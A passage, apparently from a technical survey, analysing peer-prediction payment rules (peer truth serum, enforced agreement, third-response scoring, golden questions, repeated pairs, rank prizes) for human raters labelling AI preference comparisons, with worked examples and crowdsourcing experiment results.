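Faltings and colleagues' solution, the *peer truth serum*, pays more for matching on a rare answer. A rater whose answer matches another rater's receives C/R, where C is a fixed sum and R is the share of people who generally give that answer. A rater whose answer doesn't match receives nothing. If C is $1 and the requester expects 80% of raters to choose the long response and 20% the short one, two raters who both choose the long response get $1.25 each, and two who both choose the short one get $5 each.

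| Rater prefers | Rater reports | Chance of a match | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 0.27 | $1.36 |
| Short | Long | 0.73 | $0.91 |
| Long | Long | 0.82 | $1.02 |
| Long | Short | 0.18 | $0.91 |

Honesty is now the better choice for everyone. The rater who prefers the short answer is usually paid nothing, but the occasional match pays enough to make up for it. Someone who hasn't read the responses gets $1 on average whichever response they choose, and the requester can deduct that dollar from every payment so that guessing earns nothing on average.

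The requester must know how common each answer is. In the example, both kinds of rater can expect to earn the most by answering honestly only if the requester puts the short answer's share between 18% and 27%. If the requester used 40%, perhaps because it was the average over many comparisons, a rater who preferred the short answer would expect 68 cents for honesty and $1.21 for conforming. Faltings and colleagues show that when raters share a belief that is more accurate than the published shares, conforming can move those shares towards the truth, after which honesty earns more again. But this correction needs a steady stream of reports on the same question, and a typical preference comparison gets only a few.

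When the shares are fixed in advance, raters can also collude on the rarest answer. If everyone chose the short response, each would earn $5 without reading anything. *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) avoids this by calculating the shares from other workers' reports on a batch of similar tasks. If everyone gives the same answer on every task, its share is 100% and a match pays $1, so raters earn nothing after the deduction.

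For preference labels, the requester must decide what counts as the same answer on different tasks. Using "first" and "second" doesn't work, because raters choose each about half the time when the responses are shuffled. A match on either would then pay $2, which is plain agreement pay with a larger bonus. The requester could instead count how often raters choose the longer or shorter response, but as with Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction, that would correct only for length and not for other shared tastes.

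Faltings and colleagues prove that no payment rule of this kind can guarantee honesty for every belief raters might start with. Suppose a second rater starts out expecting 7 in 10 people to prefer the long answer, and then prefers it too. Like the first rater, this one ends up expecting 8 in 11 others to choose it. The two raters hold opposite opinions but expect the same of everyone else, so any rule based only on the reports gives them the same incentives, and at least one of them has no reason to be honest.

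### Answers that everyone can anticipate

A rater may also hide a judgment based on something other raters probably didn't notice. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, give the example of an ESP game player who recognises a woodcock but types "bird" because the other player may not know the species. They prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which people answer according to their *common knowledge*, meaning what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

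That can be much less than what each person knows separately. In a comparison adapted from one of Waggoner and Chen's numerical examples, response A is better 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, A contains an error that makes B better. The error is subtle in 35% of all cases and obvious in 25%. An expert rater finds every error but can't tell which ones other people would notice. An ordinary rater notices only the obvious errors.

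Suppose both raters initially plan to answer honestly. When the ordinary rater sees no error, A is the better response with probability 0.40/0.75, or 53%, so they choose A. When the expert finds an error, there is a 58% chance that it is subtle, so the ordinary rater has probably chosen A, and the expert chooses A too. An ordinary rater who anticipates this has no reason to choose B, even after noticing an obvious error. Both end up always choosing A, although B is better 60% of the time and both know it is better in a quarter of all cases.

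Always choosing B is also an equilibrium in this example, and it is the one that fits the raters' common knowledge, since both know from the start that B is usually better. But raters who begin with honest answers and work out their best replies don't reach it. Waggoner and Chen show that this kind of reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer when people estimate an average and lose money in proportion to the square of the distance between their reports. It isn't guaranteed to lead there when people must name the most likely option, as preference raters do.

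Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment rule that works without verification can be guaranteed to draw out more than common knowledge unless the requester makes assumptions about what people know. The peer truth serum can do better because it assumes that opinions are self-predicting and that the requester knows how common each opinion is. A requester who hires experts to catch subtle errors, but pays them for matching people who can't catch them, can't rely on such assumptions.

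### When preferences are mild

Raters usually prefer one response to some degree, but the label records only which one they prefer. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, found that this makes output agreement much less stable. In their main example, each person's impression is a number made up of a shared part and a personal part, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. People are supposed to give one answer if their number is above a threshold and the other if it is below.

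Output agreement sustains this behaviour only if the threshold is exactly zero, where opinion divides evenly. If the threshold is 0.1, a person with an impression of 0.11 should answer "high" but expects only 48% of others to do so. People just above the threshold therefore switch to "low", which raises the threshold and gives the next group a reason to switch, until everyone gives the same answer.

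Preference raters face the same problem if they lean towards longer responses on average. Suppose the average impression is 0.5 in favour of the longer response, so that 36% of raters prefer the shorter one. If all raters answer honestly, those who mildly prefer the shorter response expect most others to choose the longer one, so they do better by switching. After they switch, only 24% of raters still choose the shorter response. If raters keep adjusting to each other, that share falls to 8% in the next round and to less than 1% in the round after.

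The deduction that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed to remove blind agreement prevents this collapse, but raters settle on a threshold that the requester can't choose. In the same example, half the raters end up reporting each response, because a rater earns more by choosing the longer one only if they like it more than the average rater does. About 14% of raters mildly prefer the longer response but report the shorter one. The peer truth serum has the same effect if the requester calculates the shares from the reports, because with two answers it rewards the same choices.

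Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking raters for more detailed reports, such as low, medium or high, and then converting each report to one of two answers. This gives the requester more stable thresholds to choose from. Many preference interfaces already ask how much better one response is, so the change might require little extra work.

### The bonus for a split comparison

Honest raters match less often on comparisons that divide opinion, so reading earns them less. Suppose a share p of people prefers one response, but raters can't tell which without reading. The earlier formula for factual tasks still applies, with p in place of a careful rater's accuracy. Compared with flipping a coin, reading raises the chance of a match by

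p² + (1 − p)² − 1/2 = 2(p − 1/2)²

The next table gives the smallest bonus that covers 10 cents' worth of effort.

| Share preferring the popular response | Honest raters match | Gain over guessing | Bonus needed | Match rate from naming the popular response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 32 points | $0.31 | 90% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points | $0.80 | 75% |
| 60% | 52% | 2 points | $5.00 | 60% |

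The gain equals the match rate among careful raters minus one half, so a requester can estimate the bonus from agreement rates without knowing p. Getting 10 cents' worth of effort from a rater requires a bonus of about 33 cents at the 80% agreement that *TaP* found, and a dollar at 60%.

These figures are averages over comparisons that differ widely. Suppose a third of comparisons split raters 90–10, a third 75–25 and a third 60–40. If raters can't tell which are which before reading, a bonus of about 65 cents is enough to make them read every comparison. If they can tell at a glance, then with the same bonus they will read only those that split 90–10 and guess on the rest, so the requester will get the least careful labels on the comparisons that divide people most.

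The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. If raters know in advance which response is more popular, they match other raters more often by naming it without reading than by working honestly. At a 75–25 split and an 80-cent bonus, naming the popular response earns an average of 60 cents, while honest work earns 50 cents and takes 10 cents' worth of effort.

Raters often have to read the responses to find out which one most people would prefer. Agreement pay can then get them to read, but not to report their own taste. If everyone reads and correctly names the popular response, their labels always match, and a 20-cent bonus covers the effort however tastes are split. A requester who wants the majority's view pays much less for such a label than for an honest minority opinion. The label also contains less information, because a 60–40 split in taste and a 90–10 split produce the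 same unanimous labels.

The peer truth serum removes the reward for naming the popular response, but it pays for effort only if a rater's own taste is evidence about other people's. In the 80–20 example, suppose the rater's confidence in what they expect of others is worth ten people's answers. Reading and reporting honestly then earns $1.09 on average for each dollar of C, compared with $1 for any answer given without reading, so C must be at least $1.10 to cover 10 cents' worth of effort. If the rater's confidence is worth a hundred people's answers, one more opinion hardly changes what they expect, and C must be at least $10.10. In general, if the rater's confidence is worth n answers, C must be at least n + 1 times the cost of effort.

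A rater who knew exactly how raters' preferences split would learn nothing about others from their own preference, so no value of C would be enough to draw out a truthful answer. Experienced raters may come close to knowing the split on familiar kinds of comparison.

### When raters care about more than the average payment

All these results assume that raters try to maximise their average payment. But some raters are averse to risk, and many requesters pay a bonus only when a rater's score passes a cutoff, because this can get the same effort for less money. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that either risk aversion or a cutoff can make lying worthwhile under rules that otherwise reward honesty.

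Under the peer truth serum, the rater who prefers the short answer has a 27% chance of earning $5 by answering honestly and a 73% chance of earning $1.25 by conforming. Honesty pays more on average. But suppose this rater values money in proportion to its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much to them. Conforming is then worth more to them, at 0.81 compared with 0.61 for honesty. The risk matters less to a rater paid for the total over a thousand comparisons than to one who labels only a handful.

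A cutoff can encourage the opposite lie, always reporting "short". If the requester pays a bonus only for a top score on a single comparison, a rater must match on the short answer to earn it. An honest rater does so about 5% of the time, while one who always reports "short" does so 20% of the time.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction has a similar weakness when the requester scores a rater on only two comparisons, using each to calculate the deduction for the other. A rater gets the worst possible score only by giving different answers to the two comparisons and mismatching on both. This happens about 5% of the time if raters are right 80% of the time. A rater who would lose the job over such a score can rule it out by giving the same answer to both.

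Zhang and colleagues look for rules under which a rater who answers honestly is at least as likely to reach any given score as one who lies. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk and wherever the requester puts the cutoff. Plain output agreement has this property when opinions are self-dominating.

A requester can give any rule that rewards honesty on average the property by running a lottery in which a rater's score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. A score 70% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest gives a 70% chance. But a single lottery makes pay depend largely on luck. Zhang and colleagues measure a rule's *sensitivity*, how much the average score changes with effort relative to the score's random variation. For output agreement over 100 comparisons, replacing the score with one lottery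 cuts sensitivity to a tenth. Splitting the comparisons into batches and running a lottery for each recovers part of the loss.

Their own rule, *enforced agreement*, removes the advantage of overusing the popular answer. The requester decides in advance how many times each answer should appear among a rater's labels. If a rater gives one answer too often, the requester flips randomly chosen labels until the numbers are right, and then counts matches as in plain output agreement. The requester uses the flipped labels only to calculate pay and can train on the originals.

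Suppose a rater makes ten comparisons like the one between the long and short answers, preferring the long answer in eight and the short one in two, and the other raters report honestly. The table gives the expected number of matches.

| Scoring rule | Rater is honest | Rater always reports "long" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain output agreement | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Enforced agreement, five of each | 5.2 | 5.0 |
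| Enforced agreement, eight long and two short | 7.1 | 6.8 |

A rater who always reports "long" gets some of those labels flipped at random, while an honest rater reports "short" where it is most likely to match. Zhang and colleagues prove that with two answers and self-predicting opinions, enforced agreement favours honesty at every cutoff and whatever numbers the requester chooses. Unlike the peer truth serum, it doesn't require the requester to know how common each answer is, though a good estimate helps because honesty has a larger advantage when the target is close to the real split. The advantage is still small, so with the target of eight and two, it takes a bonus of about $3.44 per match to cover 10 cents' worth of effort per comparison.

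Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in simulations based on two real datasets, one of people's judgments about whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis and the other of their sentiment labels for tweets. With two possible answers, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the rules that favour honesty at every cutoff, unless the two answers were almost equally common. Once the split was more than about three points from even, it beat the lottery version of the peer truth serum, even with a target of half and half.

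They also simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 of 500 tasks, and calculated what a requester would have to pay for a given level of effort. Enforced agreement with a cutoff at the 75th percentile of scores cost less than any rule tested that paid in proportion to the score, and the saving grew as the requester asked for more effort. The simulated workers chose only how much effort to put in and always reported what they saw, so the simulation didn't test whether people would be honest.

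When a question has three or more possible answers, enforced agreement keeps its full guarantee only in special cases, so a requester who pays for ratings on a five-point scale can't rely on it. The guarantee also doesn't cover contests in which the highest-scoring raters win the bonus, because raters' scores depend on each other's labels, and a rater might improve their rank by lying even if the lie lowers their own score.

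## Payment rules built for comparisons, and checks that replace agreement

The peer truth serum and enforced agreement treat each comparison as a separate question, although comparisons of responses to the same prompt are related. If most people prefer response A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C as well. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this link in a payment rule that needs no second label for the same pair.

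### Scoring a choice by a third response

One rater compares response A with response B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. The first rater gains a point for agreeing with the second and loses a point for agreeing with the third. Two raters agree if both choose the response named first in their pair, or both choose the one named second. Once the first rater has chosen, the score depends only on how C does in the other two comparisons.

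| Result for C | Score for choosing A | Score for choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Beats B, loses to A | +1 | −1 |
| Beats A, loses to B | −1 | +1 |
| Beats both, or loses to both | 0 | 0 |

If C does better against B than against A, A is probably the better response. The requester multiplies the score by a sum of money, as with Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction.

The rule relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more often than either of those:

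P(A beats C) > max(P(A beats B), P(B beats C))

The Bradley-Terry model has this property because its score gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A beats C 88% of the time.

Suppose most people prefer A to B. A third option, C, then does better against B than against A, wherever it ranks. If C is the best of the three, it beats both, but it beats B more often. If C is in the middle, it usually beats B and loses to A. If C is the worst, it loses to both, but it loses to A more often. A rater who prefers A has reason to think that most people do too, and therefore expects to score more by reporting that preference.

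For a worked example, take three responses whose six possible rankings are equally likely, and raters who are right about any pair 80% of the time. If A really ranks above B, then C ranks above B in two of the three remaining orders, so C beats B with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If B ranks above A, that probability is 0.4. A rater who prefers A is 80% sure of being right, and so expects C to beat B with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. By the same reasoning, C beats A with probability 0.44. Choosing A earns 0.12 points on average, and choosing B loses 0.12. (Equal accuracy on every pair falls just short of the strict condition, but Chen and colleagues show that the rule still works in this case.)

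Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more. Raters who all flip coins or all choose the first response earn zero on average. Raters who all report the opposite of their judgment earn the same as honest ones. Equilibria in which raters use different strategies might pay more, but Chen and colleagues consider them unlikely because they would require complex coordination.

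The model leaves out effort. Its raters already have an opinion and decide only whether to report it, though Chen and colleagues think the rule could be extended to a choice between working and not working. In the example, guessing earns an average score of zero, so a rater whose effort costs 10 cents must be paid at least 83 cents per point to make reading worthwhile. A bonus for plain agreement has to be only 56 cents per match, because reading raises the chance of a match by 0.18. If nobody else reads, a rater's score averages zero whatever they do, so nobody reading is still an equilibrium.

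### When raters don't share a ranking

Honest reporting can lose points on average if the best and worst responses are hard to compare, perhaps because they take quite different approaches. Chen and colleagues give an example in which raters pick the better of two adjacent responses in the ranking 90% of the time, but pick the best over the worst only 60% of the time. An honest rater would then average −0.11 points and would do better to report the opposite.

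The proof also assumes that both responses are equally likely to win before anyone reads them. Suppose everyone can see that A is short, C is of medium length and B is long, and knows that 80% of raters prefer the longer of any two responses. A rater who prefers A to B expects C to beat B 20% of the time and A 80% of the time. On average, the rater loses 0.6 points by answering honestly and gains 0.6 by naming the longer response.

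Chen and colleagues acknowledge that polarised preferences can make lying profitable. They expect people to agree widely about the quality of AI responses, but the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggest that people often don't.

Raters can also still profit from a shared shortcut. Ranking any three responses by length produces no contradictions, so raters who all choose the longer response average 0.33 points, nearly three times what careful raters earn. Raters who all copy one AI with a stable ranking would do equally well.

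### Tests on sushi and music

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a Japanese survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what each person would have earned, averaging over 100 random draws of three kinds of sushi and two other people. Payments could range from −2 to 2, twice the scale used above.

| Group | People | Average payment | Share with a positive average |
|---|---|---|---|
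| Everyone | 5,000 | 0.138 | 78.5% |
| Women aged 30–49, Kanto and Shizuoka | 249 | 0.137 | 76.3% |
| Women aged 5–29, Kanto and Shizuoka | 146 | 0.175 | 84.2% |
| Women aged 30–49, Hokuriku | 23 | 0.105 | 69.6% |

When the researchers replaced all the answers in the group of 249 with random ones, only about half the people had a positive average. The rule worked even though 69% of the possible triples in that group met the strong transitivity condition. Some of the negative averages among honest people may be due to the random variation that remains after 100 draws.

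The incentive was weak, though. An average of 0.138 corresponds to 0.07 points on the earlier scale, so the bonus would have to be about $1.45 per point to cover 10 cents' worth of effort. The test also compared honesty only with random answers. A person who always named the more popular kind of sushi might have earned more than an honest one. Nobody in the survey was paid by this rule, so the data can't show how people would respond to it.

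The second test used a different version of the rule, which pays people for agreeing with a friend and charges them for agreeing with someone who isn't a friend. It used data on whether 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm listened to a particular artist. For Lady Gaga, 76% of users had a positive payment, with an average of 0.37. For the Beatles, the figures were 68.5% and 0.137.

These results support the principle behind both versions, which is to reward a person for agreeing with whoever is more likely to share their opinion and charge them for agreeing with whoever is less likely to. Chen and colleagues prove that no other payment makes honesty strictly best in every such case, apart from rescaling this one or adding sums the person can't influence. A requester who knew which raters had similar tastes could apply the principle directly to preference labels.

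### Three responses and more comparisons

A requester with only two responses per prompt would have to generate a third and buy labels for the new pairs. Chen and colleagues put the total at no more than six times the original number of comparisons, counting each of the three pairs in both orders. If presentation order doesn't affect raters' choices, one label per pair should be enough, because the requester can score each rater against the other two.

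The requester can train on all of the additional labels. This rule buys one label for each of three pairs, while plain agreement buys two labels for one pair.

### Checking labels against an expert's

An expert who relabels some of a rater's comparisons frees the rater's pay from what other raters do. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels the expert would have to check. In their model, a rater attends to a share v of comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. If an attentive rater picks A with probability p and the expert picks it with probability e, the two match with probability

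1/2 + 2v(p − 1/2)(e − 1/2)

Suppose p and e are both 0.75 on every pair. A fully attentive rater matches the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs matches 60% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 4,100 checked labels.

An inspector who knew how opinion split on each pair would need to check fewer labels, because a vote against a 95% majority is more suspicious than a vote against a 55% majority. Liu and colleagues estimate that even this inspector would need at least 100 to 500 checked labels to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, three public datasets in which many pairs divide opinion. The inspector would need far fewer on a fourth dataset, Skywork, because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

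If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to check a few hundred of them each week. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling, and it would still need some way to check the experts.

### Showing a rater the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues propose comparing raters with themselves instead. The requester shows some pairs twice and counts how often the rater makes the same choice. If an attentive rater contradicts themselves with probability d/2, the two choices match with probability

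1/2 + v(1 − d)/2

With d = 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues use in a simulation, a fully attentive rater repeats 99% of choices and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats 89%. About 60 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two raters apart with the same 5% risk of error, compared with 4,100 checks by an expert.

The formula assumes that a rater who attended to a pair the first time also attends to it the second time. If attention is instead independent on each viewing, as in the earlier example of repeated comparisons, a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats only about 81% of choices, which makes the guessing easier to detect.

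Real raters may be less consistent than this, especially on close pairs where they make up a preference on the spot. But in the example with the expert, repeated pairs remain more informative unless attentive raters contradict themselves more than 37% of the time. Repeating pairs doesn't penalise unusual tastes, because a rater who always prefers short answers is as consistent as one who always prefers long ones.

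For the same reason, it can't catch a consistent shortcut. A rater who always picks the longer response repeats every choice and gets a perfect score. So does one who copies a chatbot that gives the same answer each time, or who recognises a repeated pair and remembers the earlier choice. Reversing the order of the responses on the second viewing would catch raters who always pick the first one, but not the raters described above.

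Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that inattentive raters choose at random. A bonus for consistency would give those raters a reason to adopt a rule instead, such as choosing by length. This rule would pay even a rater who was the only one using it, whereas under plain agreement it pays best if other raters use it too.

### All-or-nothing and proportional bonuses

The requester must also decide how to turn the results of these checks into pay. An *all-or-nothing* bonus goes to raters who pass a set number of checks. A *linear* bonus rises in proportion to the share they pass. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal case in which the requester can see how attentive a rater is and reward that directly.

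The requester falls short of the ideal because raters dislike risk. Even an attentive rater can fail some checks by bad luck, so the requester has to pay extra to compensate for that risk. If raters cared only about their average pay, a linear bonus based on a single check would achieve the ideal.

With n checks, the gap between the requester's payoff and the ideal shrinks at these rates:

Linear bonus: 1/n

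All-or-nothing bonus: 1/√(n log n)

Increasing the number of checks from 50 to 200 cuts the gap to a quarter of its size with a linear bonus, but only to about 43% with an all-or-nothing bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can shrink the gap at a faster rate than the linear bonus does.

An all-or-nothing bonus improves slowly because raters respond to better checks by easing off. With many checks, a rater well above the pass mark is almost certain to get the bonus, and can save effort by drifting down towards the mark. The rater stops only when the risk of failing starts to matter, so that risk never gets very small. Other researchers found earlier that the gap shrinks exponentially when workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort, because they can't ease off slightly.

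More informative checks help under both schemes. If the requester wants raters to attend to 90% of pairs, and the other numbers are as before, a linear bonus needs about 66 times as many expert checks as repeated pairs to get equally close to the ideal. In simulations based on the four datasets, repeated pairs generally came closer to the ideal than expert checks. Their advantage was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where opinion is most evenly divided.

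### Golden questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, studies comparisons with known answers. The requester estimates a rater's commitment from the rater's answers to these comparisons and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The gap from the ideal shrinks at the same slow rate as with other all-or-nothing bonuses, for the same reason. Liu and colleagues note that a linear bonus would shrink it faster but give the requester less control over how much effort raters choose.

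Besides raters who flip a coin on some pairs, they model raters who read everything less carefully, which shrinks the gap between the two responses' scores by a factor t:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t(r_A − r_B)))

A fully committed rater has t = 1, and one who guesses on everything has t = 0. On the wine stain comparison, a rater who skims, with t = 0.5, picks A 62% of the time, the same as a rater who flips a coin on half the pairs. On a golden question that 99.99% of attentive people would get right, the coin-flipper is wrong 25% of the time and the skimmer only 1% of the time. Very easy golden questions can therefore catch raters who flip a coin on some comparisons, but not those who skim.

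Liu and colleagues recommend golden questions that have a clear answer and look like ordinary comparisons. To find them, the requester runs a reward model over the dataset and picks the pairs on which its prediction is furthest from 50%. Experts can then remove doubtful ones. Liu and colleagues tested six datasets, and on most of them the model's prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

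A rater who copies a chatbot's answers would probably pass nearly all the questions chosen this way, because the pairs that are easiest for a reward model are likely to be easy for a chatbot too. The planted errors discussed earlier avoid this problem only if the rater doesn't consult a second AI.

The researchers tested golden questions on 90 Prolific workers. Each worker chose the safer response in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, two of which were golden questions, and could earn a bonus of half the base payment by getting both right. For half the workers, the two golden questions looked like any other pair. For the rest, the same two pairs came with an instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

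| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy, failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructions to select a response | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions are better at identifying careful workers. The evidence is thin, because with 45 workers per group and seven pairs each, a four-point gap between the two differences could easily be chance. The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because one instruction, as printed in the paper, tells workers to select a response that explains how to make an ex-partner feel bad. A worker who followed the main instruction and chose the safer response would have failed the check.

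The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it doesn't show whether golden questions made anyone work harder. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so it provides little evidence about close comparisons.

### Paying by rank

All these checks produce a score, which the requester has to convert into money without ever charging a rater. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) gives an example of how expensive that can be. A worker scores 10 on average with full effort and 9.9 with 90% effort, and the lowest possible score is zero. Full effort costs the worker $10 and 90% effort costs $9, so the additional 0.1 points must be worth at least $1. A linear payment must therefore offer $10 per point, which pays the worker an average of $100 for $10 worth of effort.

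The requester could first subtract 9 points from every score to bring average pay down to $10, but workers who scored below 9 would then owe money. Liu and colleagues' linear bonus does well partly because their model permits negative payments.

Zhang and Schoenebeck propose ranking workers by score and giving prizes to those at the top. The cheapest set of prizes depends on how workers feel about risk:

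- If workers care only about average pay, a single prize for the winner is cheapest, provided it is large enough to cover everyone's effort on average. Otherwise, the requester can split the money equally among a larger group at the top.
- If workers particularly dislike earning less than their effort cost them, the winner gets the most, a middle group gets just enough to cover its effort, and the rest get nothing.
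- If workers are generally averse to risk, prizes shrink gradually with rank, and those at the bottom still get nothing.

The prizes must also make the job worth taking. In another of their examples, an $80 prize gets ten workers to put in $10 worth of effort each, but leaves them $2 worse off on average. Raising the prize would make them work harder still, so the requester has to divide the money differently.

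The more sensitive the score is to effort, relative to its random variation, the less the requester has to pay. Once the total prize money only just compensates the workers for their effort, greater sensitivity can't reduce that total further.

Prizes for rank can also reward lying, even if honesty gives the highest average score. Suppose ten honest raters each average 100 points with a standard deviation of 5. If one of them lies in a way that lowers their average to 98 but triples their standard deviation, their chance of coming first rises from 10% to about 27%.

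Zhang and Schoenebeck address this by adding random noise to everyone's score, which reduces the advantage of a more erratic strategy. They prove that enough noise restores honesty when only the winner gets a prize. In their simulations, noise with five times the standard deviation of the original scores was often enough. That much noise cuts sensitivity to about a fifth, so the same effort requires larger prizes. Even so, they report that paying by rank cost much less than linear pay.

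Prizes also limit what a crowd can gain from a shortcut. If all raters choose the longer response, their scores tie and they split the same prize money that a careful crowd would. They save only the effort of reading, whereas paying them simply for agreement would also give them a larger bonus. An honest rater among them would still come last if the scores were based on agreement.

### How many comparisons two raters must share

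Peer prediction from very few labels requires assumptions about how raters' opinions are related. For example, the method that scores a rater on two comparisons assumes that opinions are self-predicting. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) ask how many comparisons two raters must share if the requester assumes nothing about this relationship.

One approach is to design payments whose average measures how much one rater's labels reveal about the other's. This measure must be zero when the labels are unrelated and must never rise when a rater distorts their own labels. A rater then can't gain by lying, whatever the other rater does.

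| Comparisons shared by two raters | Payment rules that work for two possible answers |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | None, except paying nothing |
| 4 or 5 | One, apart from changes of scale |
| 6 or more | Several |

The only rule that works with four or five comparisons is *determinant mutual information*, which Kong proposed in earlier work. One version splits four comparisons into two halves. A half scores +1 if the raters agree on both comparisons, choosing the first response in one and the second in the other. It scores −1 if they disagree on both and each rater chooses the first response once. Otherwise it scores 0. The payment is the product of the two halves' scores.

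Careful raters who are right 80% of the time average 0.032 points under this rule. If either rater flips coins or always chooses the first response, the average is zero. The payment must therefore be about $12.35 per point to cover 10 cents' worth of effort on each of the four comparisons.

Aznag and colleagues found a version that pays the same on average and varies as little as possible for a fixed number of comparisons. They also showed that the requester can reduce the variation further by letting the number of comparisons depend on the answers so far. With a different measure, this approach needs fewer than three comparisons on average, though some pairs of raters need more.

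Four shared comparisons are easy to arrange, since a rater may label hundreds. But the proofs assume that a rater's strategy depends only on their judgment and is the same for every comparison. Choosing by length breaks this assumption. If both raters choose the longer response, and it comes first half the time, they average 0.25, almost eight times what careful raters earn.

### What each rule needs, costs and misses

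The next table compares the rules for raters who are right 80% of the time when they read, flip a coin when they don't, and need 10 cents to read a pair. It assumes that the other raters read, that checks cover 5% of comparisons, and that no single payment can be negative.

| Rule | What the requester needs | Average bonus per comparison | Can nobody reading be an equilibrium? | What still pays without judging |
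|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | Two labels for the same pair | 38 cents | Yes | A shared cue, AI or fixed answer |
| Third response | Three responses, and raters with no reason to expect either to win | 93 cents | Yes | A shared cue or AI |
| Determinant rule | Two raters who share four comparisons | $3.19 | Yes | A shared cue or AI |
| Expert checks | An attentive expert with similar tastes | 38 cents, plus the expert's pay | No | Predicting the expert's choice |
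| Repeated pairs | Raters who don't recognise repeats | 21 cents, plus pay for the repeats | No | Any consistent rule |
| Golden questions | Clear answers that raters can't spot | 20 cents, plus pay for the golden questions | No | Copying an AI, or skimming |

Paying by rank isn't in the table because it needs a score from one of the other rules and has most of that rule's weaknesses. It could lower the average bonus to about 10 cents, but the requester would have to know how much money would compensate raters for their effort.

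The third-response and determinant rules look expensive mainly because the requester must add a point to every score to keep it from going negative. Most of that cost goes away if the requester instead totals the scores over 100 comparisons and pays only when the total is positive. Under the third-response rule, this lowers the average bonus from 93 cents to about 13. Under plain agreement, doing the same after subtracting the 50 matches a guesser would expect lowers it from 38 cents to about 11. The third-response rule and plain agreement then differ less in cost than in which failures they prevent.

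When raters are paid for plain agreement, shuffling the responses separately for each rater already prevents them from agreeing without reading by all choosing the same position. The third-response rule then adds little protection, but it produces labels for more pairs. Unlike any of the agreement rules, expert checks, repeated pairs and golden questions give a rater a reason to read the responses even if no other rater reads them.

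The requester can also choose golden questions to catch a particular shortcut. If the longer response is clearly worse in half of them, a rater who always picks the longer response gets half of them wrong and earns no more than one who guesses at random. The same approach works for any other cue the requester anticipates. To catch raters who copy an AI, the requester needs pairs that the AI gets wrong and people get right, and these become harder to find as the AI improves.

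## What experiments with paid workers show

All these bonus levels rest on the assumption that raters know roughly how much more they would earn by reading, and act on it. Most experiments on how people respond to such pay used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where requesters post short tasks for anyone to take. Requesters can add a bonus for good work. They can also reject bad work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating.

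### More work, but not better work

In an experiment by Mason and Watts (2009), workers who were paid more did more work but were no more accurate. They put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order at one of three rates of pay, according to a Penn Gazette report on a talk by Watts. The report also mentions a bonus for accuracy, but Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe the pay as a fixed sum per completed task. A fixed sum would make the result unsurprising, because workers would earn more by hurrying on to the next task.

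How workers were paid made more difference than how much. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) reports that Mason and Watts also found that workers tried harder when they were paid only for finishing a whole bundle of tasks than when they were paid for each task.

Yin and colleagues varied the size of a performance bonus. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind, either clicking a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes or finding all five differences between two pictures. Each task paid one cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for success. Among workers offered the same bonus for both tasks, 100 at each level, the size of the bonus had no detectable effect on how well they did or how long they spent.

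Changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect scores. When it rose from 4 to 32 cents, workers' scores on the pictures improved by 0.3 differences more than when it stayed at 4. When it fell from 32 to 4 cents, their scores dropped by 0.76 relative to workers who kept the 32 cents. These figures exclude workers who couldn't say afterwards whether the bonus had changed, so the effect on an ordinary crowd is probably smaller.

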